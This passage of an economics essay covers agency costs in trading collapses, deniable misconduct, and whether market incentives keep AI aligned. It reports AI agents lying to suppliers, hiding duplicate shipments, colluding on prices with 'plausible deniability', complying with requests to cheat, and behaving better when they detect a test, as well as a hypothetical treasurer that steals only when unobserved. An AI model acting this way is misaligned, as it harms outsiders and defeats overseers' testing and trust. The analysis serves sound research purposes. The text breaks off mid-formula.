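AIG guaranteed the subsidiary's obligations, so buyers could rely on the whole group's credit. The *Hank Greenberg Fact Sheet on AIGFP* says that AIG's top credit rating had reduced or removed the need for collateral under some of these contracts. The fact sheet defends Greenberg, AIG's former chief executive, and blames the losses largely on changes made after he retired in 2005, but its point about collateral does not depend on who was to blame.

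*AIG Remains in TARP* (2012), a report by the inspector general for the government's bailout program (SIGTARP), describes how swaps linked to American mortgages caused a severe cash shortage and a series of credit downgrades at AIG in 2008. AIG's guarantee of its subsidiary passed the subsidiary's losses on to the parent company, and when the parent could not pay either, the government stepped in.

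The government committed up to $182.3 billion specifically to AIG, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* (2017), and had paid out as much as $141.8 billion by April 2009. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Public Disclosure As A Last Resort* (2010) put the payments to the swap buyers at $62.1 billion. In return for its help, the government received interest, dividends and much of AIG's stock, and it still owned 61% of the company in June 2012. The $141.8 billion is therefore the amount taxpayers had at risk, not their final loss.

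### Residual loss or externality?

| | Owners | Lenders | Counterparties (those on the other side of the trades) | Rescuers | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Barings** | Lost the company, with recorded capital of about £350 million | Bondholders lost about £110 million | ING promised to pay what Barings owed them | ING put in £660 million and got the business | Nothing |
| **Knight Capital** | Bore the loss of more than $460 million | No known loss | Gained what Knight lost, as a group | Investors put in new money for a stake | Nothing |
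| **Société Générale** | €4.9 billion before tax | Nothing | Received payment in full | None | About €2.2 billion in lower taxes |
| **AIG** | Lost most of the company to the government | Protected by the rescue | Swap buyers received $62.1 billion | The government | Up to $141.8 billion at risk |

The amounts in the owners' column are residual loss. At Barings this loss was larger than £350 million, because the shareholders also lost the clients, staff and name to ING, and that figure did not include them. A trading loss can therefore exceed a firm's recorded capital without exceeding V*, the firm's value under a perfect agent.

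The bondholders' £110 million was beyond what the owners could lose, but it was not an externality in the usual sense, because the bondholders had charged interest for the risk. Those who lent in 1994 relied on financial statements that left out the losses in account 88888, so they charged too little interest. They were victims of a fraud, but unlike the flower wholesaler, they could have asked questions before lending.

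Taxpayers had no such chance with AIG. Nobody had paid them to stand behind its swaps, so the risk they took on in 2008 was an externality, even though the government later received something for it. The tax relief at Société Générale is harder to classify. *Questions grow over SocGen's 2.2 billion euro tax rebate in Kerviel affair* (Orange) describes the rebate as a source of lasting controversy. But a state that taxes a bank's profits already shares in its good years, so its position is closer to a silent partner's than to an outsider's.

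At Knight, the outsiders were investors who traded the same shares that morning. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of trading and prices moved by more than 10%. The SEC notes that some people got worse prices as a result and others got better ones. Those who got worse prices bore an externality, though nobody has calculated the total.

Much of the money lost in these cases went to other parties. Whoever took the other side of Leeson's bets collected what he lost, whereas nobody collects anything when $2.5 million worth of flowers rots. A £927 million trading loss therefore leaves society much less than £927 million poorer, unless the firm's failure spreads to others, as the American government feared AIG's would.

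### What contained the damage

A futures exchange revalues each position every day and demands payment from whoever has lost money, rather than waiting until the contract ends. Traders call this demand a margin call. If the firm with $2 billion in positions loses 1% a day, it must pay $20 million every day, and its managers have five days to notice before its capital is gone. If the firm fails to pay, the exchange can close the position, which stops the loss from growing.

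A clearing house takes the other side of every trade on the exchange, so buyers and sellers do not depend on each other's solvency. If a member fails, the clearing house normally uses that member's deposits first and then a fund that all members pay into, so it has a reason to watch its members closely. Neither Barings nor Société Générale followed up properly when an exchange contacted it. The Independent reported that the Singapore exchange asked Barings about a $100 million discrepancy in account 88888 seven weeks before the collapse. The European exchange Eurex wrote to Société Générale in November 2007, two months before the bank discovered Kerviel's bets.

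Margin calls also fail as a warning if the firm simply pays them. Barings in London sent money to its Singapore office until it had advanced twice the group's capital. Barings missed a payment on February 23, 1995, three days before it went into administration. Société Générale's *Explanatory note about the exceptional fraud* (2008) says the bank routinely paid Kerviel's margin calls because futures on that scale were normal for a large investment bank. At AIG, some demands for collateral came only once the firm was weak, because its good credit rating had excused it from them earlier.

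Position limits did little to contain the losses in these cases. Kerviel's manager checked the desk's risk against its €125 million limit, but the check counted the fictitious trades as real. At Knight, the account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the program from sending orders, and enforcement depended on a person watching a screen that did not display the limit.

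Knight had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one trading group but none for the program that failed, although an SEC rule already required brokers to block orders that would exceed preset limits. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake. It fixed that system but did not consider whether others might fail in a similar way. Staff had the authority and ability to disconnect the program throughout, so this was not a loss of control. But they had no instructions on when to disconnect it, and it kept trading for 45 minutes while they looked for the fault.

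### Which safeguards work outside finance?

Limits and automatic stops are easy to copy. The party-supply firm's purchasing agent already has a limit of $40,000 per order. A cap of 100 price queries an hour would have protected the flower wholesaler at almost no cost, provided the software enforced it rather than just emailing the owner. The agent also should not keep the only record of its queries. Leeson and Kerviel both got around their limits by entering false trades, and an AI agent that can edit its own logs could get around its limits too.

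Margin calls are much harder to copy. They work because a futures position has a daily market price and someone has a contractual right to demand the money. If the grid company's agent becomes more likely to cause a blackout, no price changes and no household can ask for a deposit. Prepaid computing credit is a partial substitute, since an agent stops when the credit runs out, but it doesn't cap the harm, because a single command that uses little credit could black out a region.

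A clearing house also depends on everyone affected having joined it. Grid companies could pay into a shared fund for victims, which would give them some reason to watch one another. But households would still have no say in which companies could join or how much each had to deposit.

A trading firm can usually sell a bad position. Société Générale sold €49 billion of futures in three days while keeping its sales to about 8% or less of the trading in each index. The bank took a heavy loss, but the position could then do no more damage. Engineers who switch off the grid agent have no similar way to end the harm, because the power stays off until someone replaces the transformers.

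## Principals who profit from misconduct they can deny

Leeson and Kerviel broke their employers' rules and lost their employers' money, so the owners would have wanted to catch them earlier. Owners have less reason to look for misconduct when an agent harms outsiders and the firm keeps the profit.

Suppose the debt-collection company is still solvent and can still switch off its AI agent. The agent collects $2 million a year for the company's clients, who pay a 25% commission, or $500,000. The owner tells the agent to collect $2.6 million but doesn't say how. It calls people who owe nothing and threatens them with arrest, which brings in the extra $600,000 and earns the company another $150,000 in commission. If there is a 5% chance each year that a regulator notices and fines the company $1 million, the expected fine is $50,000, so the owner gains $100,000 on average.

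### A negative residual loss

If the owner cares only about money, a perfectly obedient agent would have made the same calls. V* then already includes the profit from the threats, so the residual loss is zero.

Few owners would publicly describe a perfect agent that way. If V* instead means the firm's value under an agent that earned all it could within the law, the residual loss is minus $100,000 a year.

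This reverses Jensen and Meckling's argument that an owner gains from monitoring. Paying a clerk $30,000 a year to listen to the agent's calls would cost this owner $130,000, because she would also lose the $100,000 profit from the misconduct. She does better without the clerk, and her company's accounts will show very little agency cost, as those of an honest, well-run company might.

An owner with a conscience can have an even stronger reason not to look. Suppose she would give up $150,000 rather than knowingly frighten people out of their money. If she hears about the threats, she will stop them and lose the $100,000. Otherwise she keeps the money without guilt, so she may avoid listening to the calls even if listening is free.

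### How an owner can profit without giving an order

The owner sets a target that the agent cannot easily reach by lawful means. She does not tell the agent to break the rules, and may even send out a code of conduct that forbids it, but she checks results and not methods. The firm keeps the profit as long as nobody complains, and if the misconduct comes out, she blames the agent. Bad intent is hard to prove because honest firms also set ambitious targets and leave the methods to their staff.

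In 2016 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined Wells Fargo $100 million because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened about two million deposit and credit card accounts that customers may not have authorized. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people, and its chief executive, John Stumpf, told a Senate committee that the company had not orchestrated any scheme. In 2020 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. Deniable misconduct can therefore hurt the owners too, but only if somebody uncovers it.

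Human subordinates have some defenses against this arrangement. A debt collector who expects to take the blame can refuse, ask for more pay, or keep the emails in which her manager pressured her. An AI agent has no career or freedom to protect, and the owner can replace it with another supplier's product and announce that the problem is solved.

Pressure can change what an AI agent does. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) told AI coding agents that their last three attempts at a task had failed and that the team lead had criticized them. The experiment used this pressure because Ozer and Nti (2026) had found that repeated failure was the only kind of pressure that increased cheating. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run small simulated businesses, many of which went bankrupt. Losing money changed which tools the agents used to recover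 their losses, and they often chose harmful ones, such as dealing on the dark web.

### Experiments on ignorance and blame

Economists have tested parts of this mechanism on people. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang asked participants to choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each. Of 19 participants, 74% chose the equal split.

Another 32 participants were not told what the stranger would get. They knew only that they themselves would get $6 from one option and $5 from the other. A coin toss had decided whether the $6 option gave the stranger $1 or $5. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% did not click. Among those whose hidden payments matched the original choice, only 38% chose the equal split.

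These samples are small, but later experiments have mostly produced similar results. In *Ignorance by Choice*, Vu and colleagues (2023) combined results from more than 6,000 participants and found that about 40% avoided free information about how their choice would affect someone else.

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, gave participants $10 to divide with a stranger over several rounds. Some made the division themselves. Others had to hire an agent to do it, so they could truthfully say that someone else had made the division. Agents earned more when more participants hired them. Nobody told the agents to be selfish, but participants could see what each had done and switch to one who shared less. Strangers received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

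*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested whether people who delegate an unfair decision are punished for it. In groups of four, one participant chose between 5 points for everyone and an unfair split that gave 9 points each to the chooser and a second participant and 1 point each to the other two. The chooser could also let the second participant decide. Afterwards, one of the two who stood to lose could pay to take points away from the others. When the first participant delegated and the second chose the unfair split, the second received most of the punishment. Participants also delegated much more often when they could be punished.

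*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) found that people who delegated a task to an algorithm escaped punishment more easily than those who delegated it to a person. An owner might expect to take more of the blame when using a machine, since nobody can take points away from a program. In the experiment, the result of a logic task determined a third person's payment. Participants could rely on their own performance or delegate to an agent, which was another participant for some and an algorithm for others. The algorithm made as many mistakes as the people in the room, so ability could not explain the difference in punishment.

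In laboratory experiments, the participants who punish see only who made the decision. A court can ask what the principal knew and wanted, but customers and voters usually know little more than those participants did.

### Asking a machine to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine reports for them. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting ten sixes paid 60 cents whatever the die had shown. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others gave instructions to a simple program that reported for them.

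The instructions differed in how openly a participant had to ask for cheating. One group wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". Another chose which set of example reports the program would learn from. A third turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | About 95% |
| With a rule for each number | About 75% |
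| By choosing example reports | About 50% |
| By setting a dial | About 15% |

The first study had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were very similar. Köbis and colleagues had expected the dial and the examples to increase cheating because they make it easier for participants to deny what they wanted. They had not expected honesty to fall among people who wrote explicit rules, so deniability is probably not the whole explanation, and having a machine type the number may itself make lying easier.

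But an owner who uses a language model normally gives instructions in words. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for both human and machine agents. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they did not ask for significantly more from machines than from people. Some only hinted at it. One, quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), told the agent to do the right thing and added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

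The agents' behavior differed far more than their instructions did. Another 975 people acted as human agents and were offered a bonus for following the instructions, but many refused to cheat. When asked to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79%.

A further study taxed participants' earnings at 35% and gave the proceeds to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity. Here people did ask for slightly more cheating from machines than from human agents. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of income and human agents to declare 85.0%. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, while machines carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. If people behave at work as they did in the experiment, and 100 owners each ask for a fraud, human staff will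 commit at most about 40 and machines at least about 60.

Warnings reduced the machines' cheating. The most effective warning explicitly forbade misreporting and appeared at the end of the participant's own instruction. The owner writes that instruction, and an owner who profits from cheating has no reason to add the warning. Köbis and colleagues also found that people who chose an agent by its past reports preferred dishonest agents, much as the participants in Hamman's experiment moved to agents who shared less.

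The experiment's stakes were a few cents, and its four models are now old. It also tested agents that received a dishonest request, whereas an owner who wants to deny everything would prefer an agent that harms outsiders without being asked.

### High prices without an agreement

Pricing software can let a firm profit from misconduct it can deny. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running score for each price in each situation. They were built only to maximize profit and could not communicate.

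The programs settled on prices that typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The programs had in effect learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels hold together.

The cement makers can show why this works. Suppose cement costs $100 a ton to produce and each maker sells a million tons a year at $110. A pricing agent that cuts its price to $109 might win all 2 million tons and earn $18 million that year. If its rival then cuts its price to $100 for good, neither makes a profit afterwards. Keeping the price at $110 earns $10 million every year. The cut is worthwhile only if the agent values each year's profit at less than about 44% of the same profit a year earlier (10/(1 − d) = 18, so d = 4/9),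 so a patient agent will keep the price at $110.

Calvano's programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, and few companies could afford to experiment with real prices for so long. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that rivals could also exploit such programs. Language models avoid the long training, which led Fish and colleagues (2026) to test them in the same kind of market. Their pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude, and harmless-looking changes to the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high prices went. An owner could therefore choose the wording that earns the most without knowing why it does.

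Such agents can coordinate on more than prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms that remembered earlier rounds divided up markets, each specializing in certain products, without communicating directly.

These experiments often use copies of the same agent, but real competitors differ from one another. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) studied agents built on the model DeepSeek-R1 and found that collusion weakened when the agents differed in patience or in what they knew. In the cement example, one impatient agent is enough to bring the price down. So collusion may be less common in practice than in the laboratory, although the German gas stations suggest that it does occur.

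American antitrust law forbids agreements to fix prices but not high prices as such. If the cement makers order a cartel, they commit a crime. If each buys a pricing agent and tells it only to maximize profit, and the agents then find the cartel price separately, there may be no agreement for a court to punish. The owners can truthfully deny having fixed prices, but buyers still overpay by $20 million a year.

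### Simulated businesses

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, has had many models run a vending machine business for a simulated year. This test, *Vending-Bench 2*, scores each model only by its final bank balance. In the "arena" version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. In its instructions, Andon Labs gives the models a demanding goal but doesn't ask them to deceive anyone.

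Many models have colluded in the arena. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for the earlier Opus 4.8. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later reasoned that a pricing agreement could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

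The model also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model decided what to refuse based more on how easily someone could detect an act than on how much harm it would do. If so, such an agent would suit an owner who wants deniable profits, though a few runs are weak evidence for this explanation.

In July, the testers gave the models an email address for their "management". Сизов (2026) reports in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* that every report sent there got a reply saying it had been received and might or might not be acted on, and that management never intervened. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales stopped overnight. It complained to Sol but said it would not report the scheme, and soon charged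 $2.14 too.

None of the three newer models tested in September colluded, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games.

All three deceived their suppliers, however. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had evidently made the number up on purpose, so these were not simple memory errors.

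The suppliers negotiate with the machine's operator, so they can protect themselves better than the flower wholesaler could. But they cannot charge for a risk of deception they do not know about.

Agents did not have to lie to succeed. GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the highest average balance, $15,515. GPT-6 Sol, which did lie, came second with $14,428 and cost about an eighth as much to run. An owner who looked only at balances and running costs would probably choose Sol, and so would employ a dishonest agent without having decided to.

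Good behavior in such tests has become harder to interpret. In November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had recognized the vending test and remembered reading the paper about it. The model suspected that its trading partners were fake, placed only small orders and finished twelfth. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often the model took a forbidden shortcut in a different test. Adding one line saying that the test measured agents' behavior cut the rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%.

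Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in a real business. Fable 5 considered not paying a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". So the simulations show that profit-seeking agents can harm others without being told to, but an owner cannot use them to estimate how often this would happen in her shop.

### Wilful blindness

Suppose the debt-collection agent's threats come to light and the owner says she knew nothing about them. Her denial may not protect the company from civil liability, because vicarious liability does not depend on the principal's knowledge. It matters more if a prosecutor charges her personally with a crime that requires knowledge.

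Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat some people who avoided learning a fact as though they had known it. The US Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, had copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no American patent markings, and asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The lawyer did not find SEB's patent, but the court held that Pentalpha had been wilfully blind.

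Under this test, a person must believe that a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The owner would meet both conditions if she read a few complaints about threats and then had all further complaints sent to a mailbox nobody opens. She would probably not meet them if she simply never wondered how the agent had collected another $600,000. The court said that recklessness and negligence are not enough.

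The participants in Dana's experiment who didn't click the button would probably escape too, because they knew only that there was a 50% chance of hurting the stranger and took no active step to avoid learning more. Wilful blindness therefore covers people who suspect wrongdoing and act to avoid confirming it, but people can often profit from ignorance with less effort.

### Why a firm may avoid looking

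Lawmakers can hold a company liable whatever its managers knew, so that their ignorance doesn't protect it. American federal law largely does this for crimes that employees commit within the scope of their employment and at least partly to benefit the company. But in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen showed that such strict liability can discourage a firm from looking for wrongdoing.

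An internal audit reduces a firm's expected fines by deterring some employees from breaking the law. But it also produces evidence about those who break it anyway, which increases expected fines because the authorities may obtain that evidence. If the increase is larger than the reduction, the firm will prefer not to audit.

Suppose salespeople at a large company commit 100 frauds a year, each costing an outsider $200,000. The authorities detect one in ten and fine the company $2 million each time. The company pays $20 million a year, which equals the harm its staff do. An audit costing $1 million would reduce the number of frauds to 60, but the authorities would then detect half of them.

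| | No audit | Audit, same fine | Audit, reduced fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Harm to outsiders | $20 million | $12 million | $12 million |
| Frauds detected | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Fine for each | $2 million | $2 million | $400,000 |
| Total fines | $20 million | $60 million | $12 million |
| Fines plus audit | $20 million | $61 million | $13 million |

With the same fine, an audit that saves outsiders $8 million costs the company an extra $41 million. The company would gain from the audit only if it prevented more than 81 of the 100 frauds. Raising the fine would make the problem worse, because each fraud the audit exposed would cost the company more.

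The last column shows the kind of remedy Arlen and Kraakman proposed in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). A company pays a smaller fine for each offense if it monitors its staff, reports what it finds and cooperates with investigators, and a larger one if it fails in these duties. In the example, the smaller fine makes up for the higher rate of detection, and the company now saves $7 million by auditing.

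Arlen and Kraakman did not want to excuse such a company completely. If it paid nothing for the 60 frauds that remained, it would have no reason to consider whether a business that produces so much fraud is worth keeping. The negligence rule in Shavell's model had the same weakness.

Since 1991, the American sentencing guidelines for organizations have reduced fines for firms that run compliance programs or report their own misconduct. The reduction has to be large enough to offset the added risk of detection from these measures, which is hard to calculate, and courts must distinguish real audits from those that exist only on paper. Arlen has since argued that the guidelines offer large companies too small a reduction.

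OpenAI faced this dilemma after its models broke into Hugging Face, because the warnings it published now help critics argue that people at the company knew what was happening. Another company's lawyers may conclude that their client should investigate or publish less. OpenAI had other reasons to be open, including the need to fix its own systems, so Arlen's effect doesn't always decide what a company does.

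AI agents change Arlen's calculation in two ways. A company that finds one fraud can correct every copy of the agent at once, whereas it would have to deal with 100 salespeople one at a time. This makes auditing more useful for preventing future fraud, even though the threat of an audit cannot deter an AI agent. But the first audit may also uncover thousands of identical past offenses, and a fine for each could ruin the company. The company therefore has a strong reason never to run that audit, unless the law reduces the fines for the offenses it uncovers.

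### Do logs make denial harder?

A manager can hint to a salesperson in a corridor and leave no record, but an AI agent's instructions and actions are usually stored on a computer. Köbis and colleagues mention that delegation to machines may leave more evidence than delegation to people, which could reduce misconduct. The participant who would "not be too sad" to earn more left that hint in writing. Andon Labs could show that Opus 5.5 had invented its price history because it had both the model's calculation and the email.

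This is a good objection when the owner has written something incriminating. It is weaker when she has told the agent only to collect $2.6 million. The log will then prove that the agent made threats, but not that she knew about them. She may have a million call records and never have opened one, and she can point out that no person could have read them all.

She also decides which records to keep, unless a law or a contract decides for her. Deleting them after a complaint may be a crime, but a policy of deleting call records after 30 days can look routine. The people who received the threats do not know the records exist and would normally have to sue to see them. Arlen's problem applies here too, because a company that expects its logs to be used against it has a reason to keep fewer.

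Even complete logs may not reveal collusion. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models as pricing agents in markets with two and three sellers and compared their written reasoning with their behavior. The model whose reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level. An investigator could read an accurate account of each decision and find no plan to collude, even though buyers were paying a collusive price.

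Investigators who have the same model and the owner's instructions can run an AI agent a thousand times and count how often it threatens someone, which they cannot do with a salesperson. If threats appeared in 340 of the runs, the owner would find it hard to call them an unforeseeable accident, especially if she could have run the same test before she set the target. But an agent that recognizes the test may behave better than it did at work. If it responded as Fable 5.2 did to one added line, the investigators would see threats in about 70 runs instead of 340.

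## Whether commercial self-interest is enough to prevent catastrophic misalignment

The debt-collection company can profit from its agent's threats because the people being threatened are not its customers. When an AI system fails the people who pay for it, its maker has a commercial reason to fix it. Some writers expect this incentive to be a large part of what makes AI safe, and the most optimistic version of their argument extends to preventing catastrophes.

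### The optimistic argument

1. A misaligned system serves its customers badly, so they prefer one that does what they want.
2. A company whose system misbehaves in public loses sales, reputation and staff.
3. The company's owners and managers would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else.
4. Companies will therefore pay for alignment, and what they pay for will prevent catastrophes as well as embarrassments.

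*If your AI model is going to sell* (Belfield, 2023) made the case for the first two steps just after OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI had spent six months on safety work before the release, and in its own tests GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests it was supposed to refuse. Belfield contrasts this with companies that had to withdraw their products and so could no longer earn anything from them. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours in 2016 because it made racist remarks, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days in 2022 because it invented academic papers. ChatGPT had passed 100 million users without being taken down.

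Belfield did not rely on self-interest alone, and expected European and American rules to require safety work soon.

On the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, benedelman asked how much of the cost of misalignment will fall on those who use AI (*All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*). Climate change is hard to address because emitters bear almost none of the cost of their emissions. A misaligned AI system might instead resemble a bad employee, or an engineer who secretly cuts corners. Such people endanger their employer, and companies take expensive steps to avoid them. benedelman was unsure that the comparison holds, and conceded that the pessimists are right if outsiders bear nearly all the costs.

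The AI treasurer that paid forged invoices is much like a bad employee, since the furniture maker bore the whole loss. The comparison fits the purchasing agent that crashed the flower wholesaler's system much less well.

Another version of the argument relies on public alarm. As AI becomes more powerful, frightening incidents will make voters and governments pay attention, and no government will let a company release a system that many experts think could kill everyone. A company that can prove its system is safe will then have the market to itself. This is plausible, but it makes the outcome depend on the government, because the company will do only as much safety work as regulators can check.

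### Buyers see behavior

Customers can judge how a system behaves when they use it, but they cannot see why it behaves that way or what it would do in situations that have not yet come up. So they reward a developer for a system that appears aligned, whether or not it is aligned.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate versions of an AI treasurer. Of these, 900 are honest, 95 steal small sums in an ordinary week, and five steal only when they can take more than $1 million unnoticed. A month of testing exposes the 95, and the developer discards them. Buyers see the share of versions that steal fall from nearly one in ten to none. But the remaining 905 still include the five that can do the most damage.

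Further training may not help. If the developer penalizes a treasurer for each theft it discovers, the treasurer can avoid the penalty either by becoming honest or by hiding its thefts better.

The forum user leogao argues that the main reason to expect society to bear the harm is that companies will respond to small frauds by AI systems with whatever training makes the frauds disappear from view. Each company acts sensibly, since its immediate problem goes away, but together they end up with systems that hide their own misconduct. leogao compares this to the overuse of antibiotics.

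Optimists reply that hiding perfectly is very difficult. If millions of copies of a system are cheating, some will slip up, and companies that discover this will fear for their profits. An experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 offers some support. The model took a forbidden shortcut much less often when one added line told it that it was in a test. This shows that good behavior in tests can mislead, but also that people can discover this. However, an ordinary customer who wasn't running an experiment would probably not have noticed.

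Customers' complaints may lead a company to curb a chatbot's bad behavior without finding its cause. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist and then threatened him. According to Belfield, Microsoft limited the number of messages in a conversation and stopped the chatbot from answering questions about itself. These changes dealt with the bad publicity without requiring Microsoft to find out why the chatbot had behaved that way, which Belfield says was unclear.

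### Small failures and rare disasters

A company learns quickly about frequent failures. If the grid company's agent makes a small switching error once a week, engineers can correct it and see within a month whether the errors have stopped. They cannot test their precautions this way against a national blackout that has a 1% chance of happening each year, because even if the precautions do nothing, there is a 95% chance of no blackout in five years.

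Optimists can answer that small failures often have the same causes as large ones. If the agent misreads its instructions, correcting the misreading would prevent both a switching error and a blackout. Small failures also serve as warnings.

How well a company learns from small failures depends on whether it looks for a cause that could also produce larger ones. Knight Capital fixed the system behind its first, smaller trading error, and ten months later another system nearly bankrupted it. Its owners bore nearly all of both losses, so they had about as strong an incentive as possible to prevent the second. If an AI treasurer waits for $1 million before misbehaving, there may be no small failure to learn from.

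### Owners who would die too

The third step of the argument seems strongest for the worst catastrophes, because nobody profits from a disaster that kills everyone. The grid company's owners, by contrast, can keep their houses and savings after a blackout.

But owners who count their own deaths in full may still take a risk that is bad for everyone else. Suppose a new AI system has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The developer has 10 million shareholders, who would each gain $500,000 from releasing it. Each would accept a 1% chance of dying for $100,000, so the release leaves each of them $400,000 better off. The other 8 billion people would each gain $2,000 from cheaper goods. Most of them are poorer than the shareholders, so suppose they would accept the same risk for $10,000. The release leaves each of them $8,000 worse off. In total, the shareholders gain $4 trillion and everyone else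 loses $64 trillion.

An optimist could object that hardly anyone would accept a 1% chance of killing their own children, for any sum. This is a fair objection to the shareholders in my numerical example, and a developer's leaders might well stop if they believed in such a risk, so much depends on what they believe. Trout lists overconfidence among the AI industry's problems, along with the "winner's curse", which originally described auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates a prize wins it and overpays. If five developers estimate the risk from the same kind of system at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, the one with the 0.1% estimate will probably release it first.

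### Rivals who may move first

Competition can make companies skip precautions that all of them want. Suppose developers A and B are each about to release a new system. If they release at the same time, each will be worth $400 billion. If one releases first, it will be worth $600 billion and the other $200 billion. Testing takes six months, and releasing without it carries a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves both companies worthless. The table gives each company's average value.

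| | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A: $400 billion, B: $400 billion | A: $180 billion, B: $540 billion |
| **A skips testing** | A: $540 billion, B: $180 billion | A: $324 billion, B: $324 billion |

A's owners are better off skipping the tests whether or not B tests, and the same is true for B's owners. Both companies therefore skip them, and each is worth $76 billion less on average than if both had tested. This is a loss to the owners themselves, since the figures exclude all harm to outsiders.

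Belfield reports that OpenAI withheld technical details of GPT-4 in 2023 partly because of the risk of "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards".

The optimists' best reply is that releasing a bad product first is worth little. Meta released Galactica two weeks before ChatGPT came out and gained nothing from it. In the example, if B tests, A will test too once skipping tests carries more than a one-in-three chance of ruin. So self-interest stops the race when skipping tests would usually end badly, but not when the chance of disaster is 10%, which would be extremely high for a product that affects billions of people.

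### Research that helps competitors

Safety research often benefits companies that did not pay for it. Suppose a method for detecting hidden aims would cost $1 billion to develop and save each of five developers $400 million in future incidents. The method would be worth $2 billion to them together, but a developer that paid for it alone and let the others copy it would lose $600 million. Trout expects developers to spend too little on safety research because much of the cost comes up front and much of the benefit goes to others.

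The developer could keep the method secret and advertise its product as the safest. This would improve its return but leave the other four systems as dangerous as before. Strong commercial demand for alignment could therefore make alignment research less open.

Developers also share a reputation. Trout considers what an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, would do to the whole industry. If one careless developer can turn the public against all five, the careful ones benefit less from their care, but they also have a reason to share their safety methods with the careless one.

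Optimists can point out that five companies are few enough to make a deal. If each paid $200 million, all of them would gain from developing the method together. Companies also publish safety work to win customers' trust, and Belfield notes that Anthropic and DeepMind had published their safety strategies by 2023. These are advantages of a small industry, though each company would still prefer that the others pay.

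Developers will pay on their own for research that makes a product easier to sell, such as work on making a chatbot polite or accurate, because they can charge for the improvement at once. Research on systems that might deceive their testers has a less certain payoff, so companies have less reason to fund it.

### When competition raises safety spending

Competition can also make companies spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in their chatbots. A chatbot sometimes gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, and the agency loses money and goodwill. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such accidents by collecting more data for safety training.

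The provider chooses its safety spending first. Each agency then bargains with it over a fee, decides how much safety training to add, and competes for bookings. An agency's cost per booking is

c = a + b/n^β

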